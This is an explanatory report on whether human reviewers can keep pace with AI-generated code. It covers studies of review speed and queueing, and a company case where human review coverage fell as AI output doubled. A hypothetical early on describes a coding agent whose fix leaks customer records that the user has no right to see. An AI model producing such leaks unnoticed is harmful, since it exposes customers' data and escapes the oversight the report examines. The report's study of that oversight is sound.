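# Human review capacity for machine-generated code, models and research output

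## What does reviewing machine-generated work involve?

Code review means having someone other than the author read a change to a program before it takes effect. Journals do something similar with research papers, as do AI companies with newly trained models. In each case, someone who did not produce the work examines it, or evidence about it, and decides whether others may rely on it. Software teams have reviewed code in some form since the 1970s, and for most of that time people wrote code slowly enough for others to keep up with reviewing it.

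At several large companies, that brake is gone. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in April 2026 that AI generated 75% of the company's new code, up from 25% in 2024 and 50% the previous fall, according to Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company's new code is AI-generated* (2026). Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that the company's model, Claude, wrote more than 80% of the code added to its codebase in May, and that the typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic warns that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it counts lines and ignores their quality. For review, though, the line count is the relevant number, because somebody has to read those lines.

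These figures are for AI developers, which may be unusual. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) notes that nobody has measured the share for the whole industry. The closest estimate it cites is from a survey by the company Sonar, whose 1,149 respondents estimated that AI had generated or "significantly assisted" an average of 42% of the code they contributed in 2025.

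### One change, from draft to merge

Anthropic's example of a task for a new employee is fixing a broken export button. An engineer might give that task to a coding agent, an AI system that plans, writes, runs and revises code with little step-by-step direction. The details here are invented, but the sequence is typical. The agent searches the codebase for the export function, edits two files, runs the program, gets an error and edits again. It may sometimes stop with a permission prompt, a request for the engineer's approval before it runs a command or changes a file. When finished, it opens a pull request, a proposed set of code changes submitted for review before it joins the shared codebase. The pull request shows the old and new lines and the agent's description of the change.

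Automatic tests run next. Each test is a small program that feeds the code a known input and compares the result with the expected one. One test might press the export button and check that a file arrives. Suppose the agent's repair does produce a file, but the file includes customer records that this user has no right to see. If nobody wrote a test for that, every test passes. This is a silent defect, a fault that the available tests do not reveal. Such defects are a large part of the reason someone reads the code after the tests run.

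At some companies, an AI reviewer, a system that comments on, approves or blocks proposed work, now reads changes first. At Anthropic, one checks every proposed change for bugs and security flaws before it can go in. In the traditional arrangement, a person then reads the changed lines, comments on them and asks for revisions. The agent revises the code and the tests run again. Once the person approves, someone merges the pull request, accepting it into the shared codebase. If everyone missed the leaking records, the team will probably hear about them from a customer, then reverse the change or fix it with another.

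People still take part in most AI coding work, though often by directing it. *AI 开始“自我改进”，我们真的完了……吗？* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (ifeng), reported internal figures for September 2026 from Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. AI wrote most of the code in 91.3% of changes, yet only 11.9% of merge requests went through with fewer than three rounds of human instruction. The remaining 88% were not necessarily reviewed, because an engineer who corrects an agent four times has steered it but may not have read the final code.

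### What an approval asserts, and who answers for it

When someone approves a change, a review tool stores their name, the time, and perhaps some comments. By approving it, the reviewer asserts roughly that they did not write the change, that they have read it and understand its purpose, and that they think it is fit to merge. The tool cannot record whether they understood it. *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review* (Bacchelli and Bird, 2013) is still a very useful description of the practice, based on watching and interviewing 17 developers at Microsoft and surveying many more. One senior developer said that in a successful review "the author is sure that his peers understand and approve the change".

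A silent approval, one with no written comment, is hard to interpret. The change may be a two-line fix that needs no comment, or the reviewer may have approved it without looking. It therefore helps to count substantive reviews separately, meaning those with at least one comment written by a person. This count would still include a review that only comments on spacing and miss a careful review that leaves no comment.

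When people wrote the code, the author was responsible for writing a change and the reviewer for letting it through, and they could repair it together. A coding agent cannot take on the author's responsibility, which leaves the engineer who gave the instruction and whoever approved the result. If those are the same person, no second person has reviewed the change, whatever the approval record contains. Google's public position emphasizes the approver's role. *Today, 75% Of All New Code At Google Is Now AI-Generated* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that Pichai described the 75% as generated by AI and approved by engineers.

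Practitioners disagree about whether humans should review machine-generated code. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), a study of a large multinational company, describes two extremes in the wider debate. Some developers insist that humans "own the merge button", while the software company StrongDM instructs its agents that "Code must not be reviewed by humans." Under StrongDM's rule, no individual vouches for any particular change, so responsibility presumably falls on the company and the people who designed its automatic checks. Standards for safety-critical software, such as air traffic systems, can make review mandatory.

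### What review is for

Finding defects is the obvious purpose of review, and it was the only purpose when Michael Fagan formalized code inspection in 1976. In his inspections, a group met to go through a program line by line. This found many faults but took a lot of time. Even before AI, most companies had traded thoroughness for speed by moving to the lighter, tool-based review described above.

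Of the 873 programmers who answered Bacchelli and Bird's survey, 44% ranked finding defects as their first reason for reviewing code, and 39% ranked code improvement first (readability, consistency and the removal of dead code). Smaller numbers named finding better solutions, spreading knowledge, keeping the team aware of changes, and sharing ownership of the code. However, when Bacchelli and Bird sorted 570 review comments by hand, they found that 29% concerned code improvement and only 14% concerned defects, most of them simple logic errors such as a wrong condition. Five comments dealt with security.

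The study's explanation was that finding defects requires more understanding of a change than any other purpose of review, and that reviewers often lack this understanding. About 91% of the programmers said that unfamiliar files take longer to review. Reviewers who knew the files gave deeper comments and caught subtler problems. When a change puzzled them, reviewers went to talk to the author in person an estimated 20% to 40% of the time.

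These findings describe people reviewing each other's code in 2012, so the percentages may not carry over to agents. Reviewers very likely still need to understand the change, and with agents this is harder in one respect. The author of a human-written change knows the reasons for it before review begins, but there may be nobody who knows the reasons for an agent's change. An engineer can ask the agent for an explanation, but nobody on the team understands the reasoning until someone reads and absorbs it.

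Review also keeps someone able to maintain the work. Managers at Microsoft valued review because it groomed "backup developers" for parts of the code that only one or two experts understood. If agents write the code and other agents check it, the number of people who understand a given part can fall to zero while every defect count looks fine. One Anthropic employee, quoted in the company's essay, described days when everything breaks and "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". This is only one person's remark, but a team that no longer understands its code will have trouble repairing its product, however good the code was when it merged.

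### Code, papers and trained models

Code is unusually well suited to human review. The reviewer can see every changed line, run the program, and trace a doubtful function to the places that call it. Time and understanding limit the reviewer, and one who reads much more than a few hundred lines an hour starts to miss things.

Reviewing a research paper involves following its argument and checking that the experiment ran as described, that the numbers come from the data, and that cited works contain the results attributed to them. Most of that evidence lies outside the paper, so reading every line is not enough. Machines can do some of the checking. CORE-Bench tests whether an AI model can reproduce a published paper's results from the original code and data. Success on it rose from roughly 20% in 2024 to nearly 100% fifteen months later, according to Anthropic. Reproducing the numbers is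 useful, but it does not establish whether the experiment measured the right thing. In a mathematical proof, the argument is the evidence, and one bad step can invalidate it. If the proof is written in a formal language such as Lean, a program can verify every step, but a person still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the theorem people care about.

People cannot usefully review a trained model by reading it. The model is a very large collection of numbers adjusted during training, and although researchers can partly work out what those numbers do, nobody can predict from them how the model will respond to a stranger's request. People therefore judge a model by records of its behaviour and by evaluations, which are sets of scored tasks. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, for instance, draws on two years of the institute's tests of leading models in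 areas that matter for national security and public safety.

Companies publish information about their own models in documents called model cards. The card for Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview* (2025) says it provides "essential information" on known limitations, mitigations and safety performance, and that a detailed technical report will follow after the model series becomes generally available. Anyone who approves of a model based on such a card is judging a summary of tests that other people chose and ran. They also can't know everything that was left out, because no list exists of all the behaviours the testers never tried, whereas a programmer reviewing code can see which files they skipped.

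### Volume, coverage, detection rate and delay

Arguments about whether people can keep up often go wrong because two speakers have different quantities in mind.

Volume is the amount of work that arrives for review. OpenAI's coding agent Codex opened more than 400,000 pull requests on the code-hosting site GitHub within two months of its release, according to *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026). The same paper notes that studies conflict on whether AI-written pull requests are larger or smaller than human ones. The unit used to measure volume matters because ten thousand small changes and a thousand big ones may contain the same number of lines but need quite different amounts of attention.

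Review coverage is the share of items that receive any review, and it has to be counted separately for human and AI reviewers. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) reports that at one company, the share of pull requests with at least one human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an AI review rose from about 19% to about 84%. Someone who quoted only the AI figures could accurately report that review had expanded, but would leave out the decline in human review.

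The detection rate is the share of defects in reviewed work that the reviewer finds. It is the hardest of the measures to get because it requires knowing how many defects the work contained. Researchers can plant defects, or they can trace later failures back to the changes that caused them, which finds only the defects that caused noticeable trouble. Bacchelli and Bird's 14% is a share of comments, not a detection rate, so it doesn't show what proportion of the defects reviewers caught.

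Delay is the time a change spends waiting for and undergoing review. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) studies 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different dates, comparing adopters with firms that had not yet adopted. After firms introduced coding agents, review times rose, a larger share of changes needed revision, and reviews contained more comments. Coding productivity increased, but review kept part of the gain from reaching the firms' output.

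A longer delay may be a failure for the business, but it can also mean that people are still reading. Suppose a team's review capacity, the amount it can check in a given time at a stated level of care, is 100 pull requests a week. If 120 arrive each week, the backlog grows by 20, and after ten weeks a new pull request waits about two weeks. The team could avoid this delay by approving 20 a week unread or by reading all 120 less carefully. The first choice lowers coverage, and the second probably lowers the detection rate. Something like the first happened at the company with the 68% coverage, which began sending some changes through AI review and automatic approval late in the study. Human-review delay dropped for many pull requests, and *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* attributes the company's ability to keep pace to bypassing human reviewers, who did not review any faster.

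### Counting the defects that escape

A simple piece of accounting connects volume, coverage and detection. Let N be the number of items, d the average number of defects per item, c the share of items that get reviewed, and p the detection rate. The items contain N × d defects altogether. A share c of those defects ends up in front of a reviewer, who finds a share p of them. The rest get through:

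**escaped defects = N × d × (1 − c × p)**

In this illustration, the coverage values are close to those measured at the company above, and the other numbers are made up. A team starts with 1,000 changes, with one defect per ten. It reviews 90% of the changes and catches 60% of the defects in them. Later the volume triples, coverage falls to 68%, and the pressure lowers detection to 40%. The two middle rows change one factor at a time.

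| Situation | N | c | p | Defects present | Caught | Escaped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 1,000 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 100 | 54 | 46 |
| Volume triples | 3,000 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 300 | 162 | 138 |
| Coverage also falls | 3,000 | 0.68 | 0.60 | 300 | 122 | 178 |
| Detection also falls | 3,000 | 0.68 | 0.40 | 300 | 82 | 218 |

When the amount of work triples, escaped defects rise nearly fivefold, from 46 to about 218. More than half of that increase comes from volume alone and would occur even if review stayed as good as before. In the last row, reviewers handle 2,040 changes, up from 900, and catch 82 defects, up from 54, so the team has improved if judged by effort or by bugs found.

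It would be hard to get back to 46 missed defects just by reading more carefully. At 90% coverage, reviewers would have to catch 94% of the defects in the changes they read. At 68% coverage it is impossible, because the unread changes alone contain 96 defects. The alternative is to lower d, the number of defects per change. If the agents' code contained about one defect in every 50 changes, compared with one in ten for people's code, the weakened review in the last row would miss no more defects than the original did.

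The formula counts every defect equally, whether it is a typing error in a menu or a leak of customer records. It also assumes that the team repairs whatever reviewers find without adding new faults, and that defects are spread evenly over read and unread changes. A team that sends its riskiest changes to people and lets the trivial ones pass will do better than the formula predicts for the same c. The values must also describe the same kind of reviewer. Combining an AI reviewer's 84% coverage with a human reviewer's detection rate gives a result that describes neither. The formula also leaves out delay, so a team can improve its result by letting the queue grow.

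## How fast can a person review before defects slip past?

The detection rate in the formula for escaped defects depends partly on how fast people read. Software teams usually quote reading speeds that Fagan published in 1976 or the better-known figures that the software company SmartBear published in 2006. Both sets come from reviews of human-written code, so they may not hold for code written by agents.

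### Fagan's inspections

Fagan designed his inspections at IBM for a team of four: a moderator, the program's designer, the programmer who wrote the code, and a tester. Each first studied the code alone. Then they met, and one of them paraphrased the program aloud, covering every branch at least once, while the others looked for errors. The moderator wrote down each error they found, and the team moved on without discussing how to fix it.

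Fagan's *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development* suggests inspecting operating-system code at 125 lines an hour during individual preparation and 150 lines an hour in the inspection meeting. At those speeds, a thousand lines takes each person nearly 15 hours, or about 59 hours for a team of four, not counting repairs. Fagan observed that most teams got worse at finding errors after two hours and recovered once they had done something else. He advised sessions of at most two hours and thought two a day acceptable.

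The insurer Aetna tried the method in 1975 on a business program of 4,439 statements. Inspections of the design and code found 38 errors per thousand statements. Testing found another 8 per thousand, and nobody found any more in the acceptance test or in six months of use. The inspections therefore caught 82% of the errors that were eventually found. The inspectors prepared at 709 statements an hour and covered 539 an hour in meetings, roughly four to six times the speeds for operating-system code. These speeds are surprising given the usual advice to slow down, but the program was presumably much easier to read.

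Later inspection studies seem to show that reviewers find far fewer errors per line when they work faster. *Recommended Practices for Spreadsheet Testing* (2007) collects several of these studies, including measurements that Russell published in 1991. Inspectors found errors in 3.7% of lines when they covered 150 lines an hour, 1.5% at 450 lines an hour, and 0.8% at 750. That is a 78% drop from the slowest speed to the fastest, but multiplying each percentage by its speed gives 5.6, 6.8 and 6.0 errors an hour, so inspectors found about six errors an hour at every speed.

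The hurried inspectors may have missed more errors because errors take time to find. But errors also take time to discuss and record, so a team would review bad code more slowly than clean code, which could produce the same result.

### The Cisco study

SmartBear's study has the same ambiguity. Developers at Cisco Systems spent ten months using Code Collaborator, a review tool SmartBear sold, on Cisco's MeetingPlace teleconferencing software. SmartBear's own summary, AgileConnection's *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever*, describes 50 developers on three continents who reviewed every change before it entered the shared code. They did 2,500 reviews covering 3.2 million lines, and the tool logged the lines, hours and defects for each.

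SmartBear's advice was to review fewer than 200 to 400 lines at a time, to read fewer than 300 to 500 lines an hour, and to stop after 60 to 90 minutes. (The Cisco reviews averaged 1,280 lines, about three times the recommended maximum, though a few enormous ones may account for that.)

The advice on size is based on a chart in which defects found per thousand lines drop sharply once a review exceeds 200 lines. For speed, the blog post *Smart Bear, Cisco, and the Largest Study on Code Review Ever* quotes SmartBear's full report, which found that reviewers slower than 400 lines an hour were above average at finding defects, while those faster than 450 were below average in 87% of cases. SmartBear concluded that above 1,000 lines an hour, the reviewer probably isn't looking at the code at all.

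The time limit has weaker support. SmartBear's summary calculates it by dividing 400 lines by a rate of 400 lines an hour, which gives one hour. It then refers to other studies and to the general observation that concentration fades after 60 to 90 minutes. The full report also notes a sharp drop in effectiveness after about an hour.

SmartBear's numbers may be right even though it had a product to sell and its summary leaves out the statistical methods. A bigger problem is that nobody assigned the reviewers a speed or a size of change. A 2,000-line change may be a mechanical renaming, which contains few defects and can be read quickly. SmartBear also counted as a defect any change to the code that would not have happened without the review, including renaming a variable for clarity. Even by that broad definition, 61% of the 300 reviews that SmartBear examined closely found no defects.

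Arithmetic explains part of the pattern. One defect in a 20-line change equals 50 defects per thousand lines, while a 400-line change must contain 20 defects to reach the same density. Very high densities will therefore appear mostly in small reviews, however carefully people read the large ones.

Density is also the wrong measure because, unlike the detection rate, it doesn't account for the defects that reviewers missed. Smart Bear's *Best Practices for Peer Code Review* defines density as the defects found in a given amount of code, "not how many there are". It also says that a review within its limits will find 70% to 90% of defects, but the density charts can't support that claim.

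Low defect density can mean that reviewers missed defects or that the code had few, and SmartBear interpreted it both ways. In the charts on size and speed, it took low density as a sign of poor reviewing. In about 15% of the Cisco reviews, the author had added explanatory notes for the reviewers, who found hardly any defects. SmartBear concluded that this code was cleaner because authors had caught their own mistakes while writing the notes. To check, it read 300 annotated reviews and found many in which reviewers argued with the notes or looked elsewhere in the code. The blogger was unconvinced, and suspected that a reviewer with a guide is less inclined to disagree. Whether notes have this effect matters more now that coding agents attach a description to the changes they submit.

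One finding from the full report does match Russell's figures. Reviewers found defects at a fairly steady hourly rate regardless of the review's size, and 94% of reviews stayed under 20 defects an hour. If that holds generally, the number of defects found depends more on how long people spend reviewing than on how many lines they cover.

### Does slower reading catch more?

*An Experiment to Assess the Cost-Benefits of Code Inspections* (Porter, Siy and colleagues, 1997), the best-known field experiment on inspections, followed a team at Lucent Technologies for 18 months while it wrote a compiler for telephone-switching software. Across 88 inspections, the researchers randomly assigned the number of reviewers, the number of sessions and the people who took part. They did not tell some reviewers to read fast and others to read slowly, which would have been a clean test of the effect of speed.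 They also put no limit on preparation time, although Lucent's custom was 300 lines over at most two hours.

In a follow-up study, *Understanding the Sources of Variation in Software Inspections* (1997), Porter, Siy and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.26 between preparation time and the number of defects each reviewer found. They left preparation time out of their statistical model because a reviewer who finds more defects spends longer preparing, so long preparation may be "a consequence, as well as a cause" of finding many defects. The size of the code, its function, and the presence of two particular reviewers explained about half of the variation in defects found, which suggests that the choice of reviewer may matter as much as reading speed.

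Porter's team also used capture-recapture to estimate how many defects the reviewers had missed. If one reviewer finds *a* defects, another finds *b*, and *m* appear on both lists, the total number of defects is roughly *a* × *b* / *m*. At Lucent the two lists often had no defects in common, so *m* was zero and the formula gave no usable estimate. The lack of overlap is only weak evidence that many defects remained, because the lists were short.

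The best evidence that speed itself matters comes from Kemerer and Paulk's *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality* (2009). They analyzed two sets of programs (371 and 246) by developers who reviewed their own work under a routine called the Personal Software Process. Unlike SmartBear, they measured the share of defects removed, and they adjusted for each developer's ability. Review speed still made a significant difference. At 200 lines an hour or slower, developers found more than half of the defects in their code, so nearly half could still slip past even at a pace well under SmartBear's ceiling. People reviewing someone else's code could do better or worse than these developers did with their own.

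NASA's records give mixed evidence on whether inspections at the recommended pace find more defects. Shull and Seaman (2008), in *Interim Report on Heuristics about Inspection Parameters*, gathered data on 2,529 inspections from 81 projects and compared those that followed the agency's guidelines with those that did not. Before 1995, inspections within the recommended number of pages per hour found an average of 15.6 defects, against 7.4 for the others. From 1995 on, the averages were 4.4 and 4.1, a difference that could easily be chance. Only 23 of the newer inspections in that comparison had followed the guideline, too few to detect a modest effect. The data also cover requirements, designs and test plans, where a page differs from a page of code.

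In the combined NASA data, inspections at the recommended pace found more defects per page but fewer per hour of effort. Together, these studies make it very likely that slower reading catches more defects, but none of them establishes a sharp limit at 400 or 500 lines an hour.

### Smaller changes, shorter sessions, more reviewers

Some large projects set tighter size limits than SmartBear did. *Does Code Review Speed Matter for Practitioners?* (2023) reports that the rules for stable Linux releases cap a change at 100 lines, and that Google's guidance calls 100 lines reasonable and 1,000 usually too large. It also notes that little numerical guidance exists, and cites a 2019 study by Baum and colleagues that found review was more effective for smaller changes.

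Splitting a large change into smaller pieces may not help reviewers find more defects. In *The effects of change decomposition on code review*, di Biase, Bruntink and colleagues (2018) ran a controlled experiment comparing reviewers who received a change as several coherent pieces with reviewers who received it whole. Those who received the pieces raised fewer false alarms and looked up more of the surrounding code, but they found no more defects. Perhaps large changes are hard to review for reasons that splitting them doesn't remove.

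Reviewing is slow and mentally demanding, and according to *Does Order Matter?* (2026), reviewers often pay less attention to the later parts of a change, so they are more likely to miss defects there. Review tools commonly list files alphabetically, so a file's name may affect how carefully people read it.

NASA's data contradict the usual rule, Fagan's two-hour limit on review meetings. Reviewers found an average of 23.6 defects in meetings longer than two hours and 7.1 in shorter ones. Shull and Seaman suspected that some of the long meetings were really several meetings added together. The gap remained after they discarded meeting times above four hours, though it rests on only 36 long meetings. Reviewers found more defects per hour of effort in the shorter meetings, so Fagan's limit may be good advice for a team short of reviewers, even if people keep finding defects after two hours.

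At Lucent, two reviewers found as many defects as four. A lone reviewer found fewer, but Porter and colleagues ran only seven single-session inspections with one reviewer before they stopped using them, and team size made no significant difference in the later model. A manager with four reviewers would probably do better to split them into pairs and give each pair a change than to put all four on one change.

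### When work arrives faster than people review it

Even a reviewer who keeps to a sensible speed has to deal with the next change. The simplest model of this has one reviewer, who takes changes in order of arrival and can finish μ of them a day on average. New ones arrive at random moments, λ a day on average, and reviews vary randomly in length. The average time a change spends in the system, waiting and under review, is then:

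**average time = 1 / (μ − λ)**

To derive the formula, let T be the average time a change spends in the system, and L the average number of other changes there when it arrives. The reviewer needs an average of 1/μ days for each of those and for the new one, so T = (L + 1)/μ. (Under the kind of randomness the model assumes, a half-finished review still needs a full 1/μ days on average.) The average number in the system also equals the arrival rate multiplied by the average time each change stays, so L = λT. Substituting gives T = (λT + 1)/μ, which rearranges to T = 1/(μ − λ).

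For a reviewer who can finish ten changes a day:

| Arrivals per day (λ) | Share of capacity in use | Average time in the system | Average number in the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 0.2 days | 1 |
| 8 | 80% | 0.5 days | 4 |
| 9 | 90% | 1 day | 9 |
| 9.5 | 95% | 2 days | 19 |
| 9.9 | 99% | 10 days | 99 |
| 10 or more | 100% | no stable average | grows without limit |

The review takes a tenth of a day in every row, and the rest is waiting. Going from 8 arrivals to 9.5 adds 19% to the work but quadruples the total time. The delay occurs because changes arrive in bunches. When five arrive in one afternoon, the reviewer can't have used the quiet morning before to get ahead. The earlier example of a team with a capacity of 100 and 120 arrivals a week left out this effect because it assumed a steady flow. A team will notice long waits well before it reaches its limit.

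When work arrives faster than the reviewer can handle it, the backlog keeps growing, as in that example. Even at exactly ten arrivals a day it grows, though more slowly, because the reviewer can't make up for hours spent idle when no work was waiting.

In teams of people, the review queue is partly self-limiting because the same people write and review the changes. An engineer who spends the afternoon reviewing isn't writing new code, so fewer new changes arrive when the queue is long. A coding agent can keep submitting changes while everyone is busy reviewing.

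Suppose agents double the arrivals from 8 a day to 16. Keeping the average time at half a day requires a capacity of 18 a day, so each review must take 56% as long as before. Someone who used to read 200 lines an hour would now have to read 360. That speed is within the limit SmartBear recommends, but it is well outside the range in which the developers in Kemerer and Paulk's study found half their defects. If the reviewer keeps the old pace and still handles 8 a day, half the changes go in unread or wait until somebody limits what the agents may submit. Adding reviewers would also help, if the company has them.

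Reviewers appear to rush some reviews and skip others. In the survey for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, 41% of developers felt pressure to review faster about half the time or more, and 28% said reviewing affected their other work that often. Colleagues also merged pull requests that often before 15% of developers could give a review they had wanted to give. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026), a survey of earlier research, lists hasty inspection, approval without comment and unreviewed pull requests among the effects of time pressure. At the company in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, the queue for substantive review never returned to its earlier speed.

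The model keeps μ fixed, so it cannot show this response. A team that starts skimming will see its queue shrink, and anyone who watches only the waiting time will think the review process has improved.

### From lines of code to reviewer hours

Suppose a team and its agents change 2,000 lines each working day. Estimates of how much reviewing that requires differ widely across the studies above.

| Basis | Speed or effort | Reviewer hours per day |
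|---|---|---|
| SmartBear's upper limit (AgileConnection) | 500 lines an hour, one reader | 4 |
| SmartBear's stricter limit (AgileConnection) | 300 lines an hour, one reader | 6.7 |
| Kemerer and Paulk | 200 lines an hour, one reader | 10 |
| Lucent median (Porter and colleagues) | 22 person-hours per 1,000 lines, including the author's time | 44 |
| Operating-system code (Fagan) | 125 lines an hour alone, then 150 in a meeting, four people | 117 |

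In the middle row, review takes ten hours a day, or 50 hours a week. In *Peer Code Review in Research Software Development* (2025), a survey of engineers who write software for scientists, 84% spent up to five hours a week on review. At five hours each, the team would need ten reviewers, or four if they all read at SmartBear's top speed. If output per engineer rose eightfold, as Anthropic reports for its own staff, the team would need 80 reviewers instead of ten. Few teams could find that many people who understand the code.

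The totals in the table differ by a factor of almost thirty. Much of the difference comes from how thorough the process is and how many people take part, but some comes from the code. With Fagan's figures for Aetna's business program, the 117 hours would fall to about 26 for the same four people. Line count is therefore a poor measure of difficulty. A reviewer may get through a renamed function that touches 900 lines in ten minutes, but need an hour and a conversation with whoever runs the login system to review one changed line in a permission check.

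Review time also depends on the number of separate changes. SmartBear recommended spending at least five minutes on any review, even of a single line. If the 2,000 lines arrive as 200 changes of ten lines each, the minimum is nearly 17 hours, more than any of the three single-reader estimates.

Reviewers also have to look for missing code. In the survey for *Breaking the Alphabet* (2026), 21.8% of reviewers said they had difficulty judging whether a change was complete, because they had to work out which files should have changed but had not. Most of the logic errors that inspectors found in Aetna's program were also omissions. In the earlier example, the agent that repaired the export button never wrote a check on which records the user may see, so a reviewer could read every changed line slowly and still miss the leak.

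## What happened to review at a company that doubled its code output with AI?

In June 2025 the technology chief of a mid-sized software company emailed its engineers a goal of using AI to double their productivity within twelve months. The company measured productivity as merged pull requests per engineer per month. Hao He and colleagues, most of them at Carnegie Mellon and Stanford, later analyzed the company's records in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, which covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. As mentioned earlier, the share of changes with a human review at this company fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an AI review rose from about 19% to 84%.

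The company, which the researchers agreed not to name, sells an online customer-support platform to other businesses. It has several hundred engineers and set no limit on their use of commercial AI coding tools. It reached the target in the tenth month. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, when about 90% of pull requests had the company's label for AI-written work.

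Reviewers were getting more changes, and the changes were bigger. The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, and the share with ten lines or fewer fell from 31% to 22%. The researchers checked these sizes because engineers could have met the target by splitting the same work into smaller pieces. Extra working days explained at most a fifth of the gain.

### How the researchers isolated the effect of AI

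The researchers compared each developer with their own past, then subtracted whatever had changed for everyone. Comparing engineers who used AI with those who didn't would have been misleading, because the early users were already far more productive than their colleagues.

Suppose one engineer starts using AI in September and goes from 20 pull requests a month to 26, a rise of 30%. Over the same months a colleague whose AI use did not change goes from 20 to 22, a rise of 10%, perhaps because of pressure from the mandate. Dividing 1.30 by 1.10 leaves about 18%, which is the estimated effect of starting to use AI. Economists call this a difference-in-differences design. It is "staggered" here because 451 developers started in different months, while another 113 had no recorded use at all. The researchers' preferred model makes the comparison for everybody at once:

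**log(pull requests) = developer's usual level + month's level + β × AI use + error**

AI use is 1 in a month when the developer used an AI tool and 0 otherwise. The month's level accounts for anything that affected the whole company, such as a holiday or a new AI model. The estimate for β was 0.20, which corresponds to about 22% more pull requests. This figure is an average, and the gain grew with use. Output rose about 12% when a developer started using AI and reached roughly 1.5 times the old level at April 2026 usage.

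All this assumes that without AI, the adopters' output would have followed the same path as their colleagues'. Output was flat in the months before developers started using AI, which supports the assumption, but some engineers may still have decided to work differently in the same month they took it up. Two stricter methods, which compared adopters only with people who had not yet started, gave smaller effects of 14% and 18%, neither significant at the 5% level. AI very likely raised output, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

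There is much less causal evidence on review. In a simpler version of the model, developers' pull requests became roughly 37% larger and took about 12% longer to review after they started using AI. If the assumption holds, adoption caused these changes. The gain from accumulated use is only a correlation, since productive engineers also accumulate use faster.

The most striking results, the company-wide changes in review, are descriptive. AI review reached nearly everyone at about the same time, which left no comparison group. After June 2025, 82% of pull requests received an AI review, whether or not the author had used AI that month. The timing strongly suggests that the increase in code contributed to the fall in human review, but the study can't show how much of the fall it caused.

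### Three times the changes, one and a half times the reviewers

Between early 2025 and April 2026, the company's volume of pull requests grew 3.1-fold. The number of reviewers grew 1.5-fold, so the load per reviewer doubled. The number of developers must also have grown about 1.5-fold, since output per developer only doubled. The ratio of reviewers to developers therefore stayed about the same, but each developer produced twice as much code to review.

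Substantive reviews, those with at least one comment written by a person, fell from about 39% of pull requests to about 21%, while silent approvals stayed near 50%. The number of substantive reviews did not fall by half, because the volume of pull requests grew. The table starts from 100 pull requests in early 2025 and applies the study's percentages to the larger volume. Its counts are approximate because the percentages are rounded and may not all describe the same months.

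| Pull requests | Early 2025 | April 2026 | Growth | Growth per reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100 | 310 | 3.1× | 2.1× |
| With a written human comment | 39 | 65 | 1.7× | 1.1× |
| Silently approved by a person | 50 | 146 | 2.9× | 1.9× |
| No human review | 11 | 99 | 9× | 6× |

The study found that people commented on more changes in total than before, but the median reviewer still commented on only about three pull requests a month, while their approvals without comment roughly doubled. It looks as if each person's careful attention was more or less fixed, and the extra changes were approved without comment or went through with no human review at all.

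Silent approval was already the most common kind of human review at the company before the mandate, and some of those approvals will have followed a careful reading. But it is hard to see how reviewers could have doubled their silent approvals while taking the same care, given how much more they had to read. The study's averages imply that changed lines per reviewer rose by a factor of roughly 2.4. Excluding the changes that no person reviewed, and assuming they were of ordinary size, the factor is still about 1.8. To read all of those lines, reviewers would have had to read nearly twice as fast or spend nearly twice as long on review.

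Bots produced about 38% of the company's review records and about half of all comments, and the researchers had to exclude this activity before counting. A manager who included it would have thought that discussion of code was thriving.

Human comments per pull request rose by roughly 40% after the mandate, even though the share of changes with a substantive review fell by almost half. The rise in comments is separate from any effect of a developer's own AI use. The comments may have been concentrated on fewer changes, or some may have been code authors' replies to the AI reviewers.

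### Why the wait got shorter again

The company's delays rose through 2025, peaked near 66 hours, and fell in early 2026. The researchers measured delay as the time within which nine in ten merged changes went from first commit (the first saved version of the work) to merge. The drop could make it look as if review had caught up.

Much of the recovery disappeared when the researchers separated the changes by depth of review. For changes that received a substantive human review, the same measure was about 63 hours before the surge, peaked near 114, and was still around 73 in 2026. The overall figure improved because more changes were merged without this slower review. The share of merged changes that received substantive review fell from a peak of about 48% to 21%.

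The slow queue stayed slow even with so much diverted from it. This is a bit surprising, since removing arrivals shortens the wait for the rest in a simple queueing model. But the same people were still approving many of the other changes, and the ones that drew comments may increasingly have been the difficult ones.

After adjusting for size, AI-written changes also waited about 15% longer for a first human review than other changes by the same author in the same month, and took about 20% longer from that review to merge. They received about 9% more human comments, went through no more rounds of revision, and were just as likely to get a human review. The researchers interpret this as reviewers engaging more with AI-written code, which counts against the idea that people approve it without careful review.

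That is a reasonable reading, but the 20% is elapsed time, which includes nights, meetings and hours the reviewer spent on other things. The comparison is also only correlational. Nobody assigned tasks to AI at random, and the researchers did not control how changes were labelled, so the labelled changes may have been harder in ways that line counts don't capture.

### Did the code get worse?

The researchers found no sign that engineers were undoing or repairing more code, as would be expected if thinner review had let a lot of bad code through. Reverts, which are pull requests that undo earlier ones, declined slightly as a share of all pull requests. The share of a developer's pull requests that were reverts did not rise after they adopted AI.

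The researchers also checked whether the author of a merged change opened a bug fix in the same repository (the store of code for one project) within seven days. This was 5.3 percentage points more likely after AI-written changes, against a base rate of 45.5%. But the same authors were also 4.8 points more likely to follow up with a new feature, which a defect should not cause. They were busier in general, and the difference between the two effects was not statistically significant. The result was the same at 14 days.

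These results are decent evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, which is all the researchers claim. For several reasons, they don't support a stronger conclusion.

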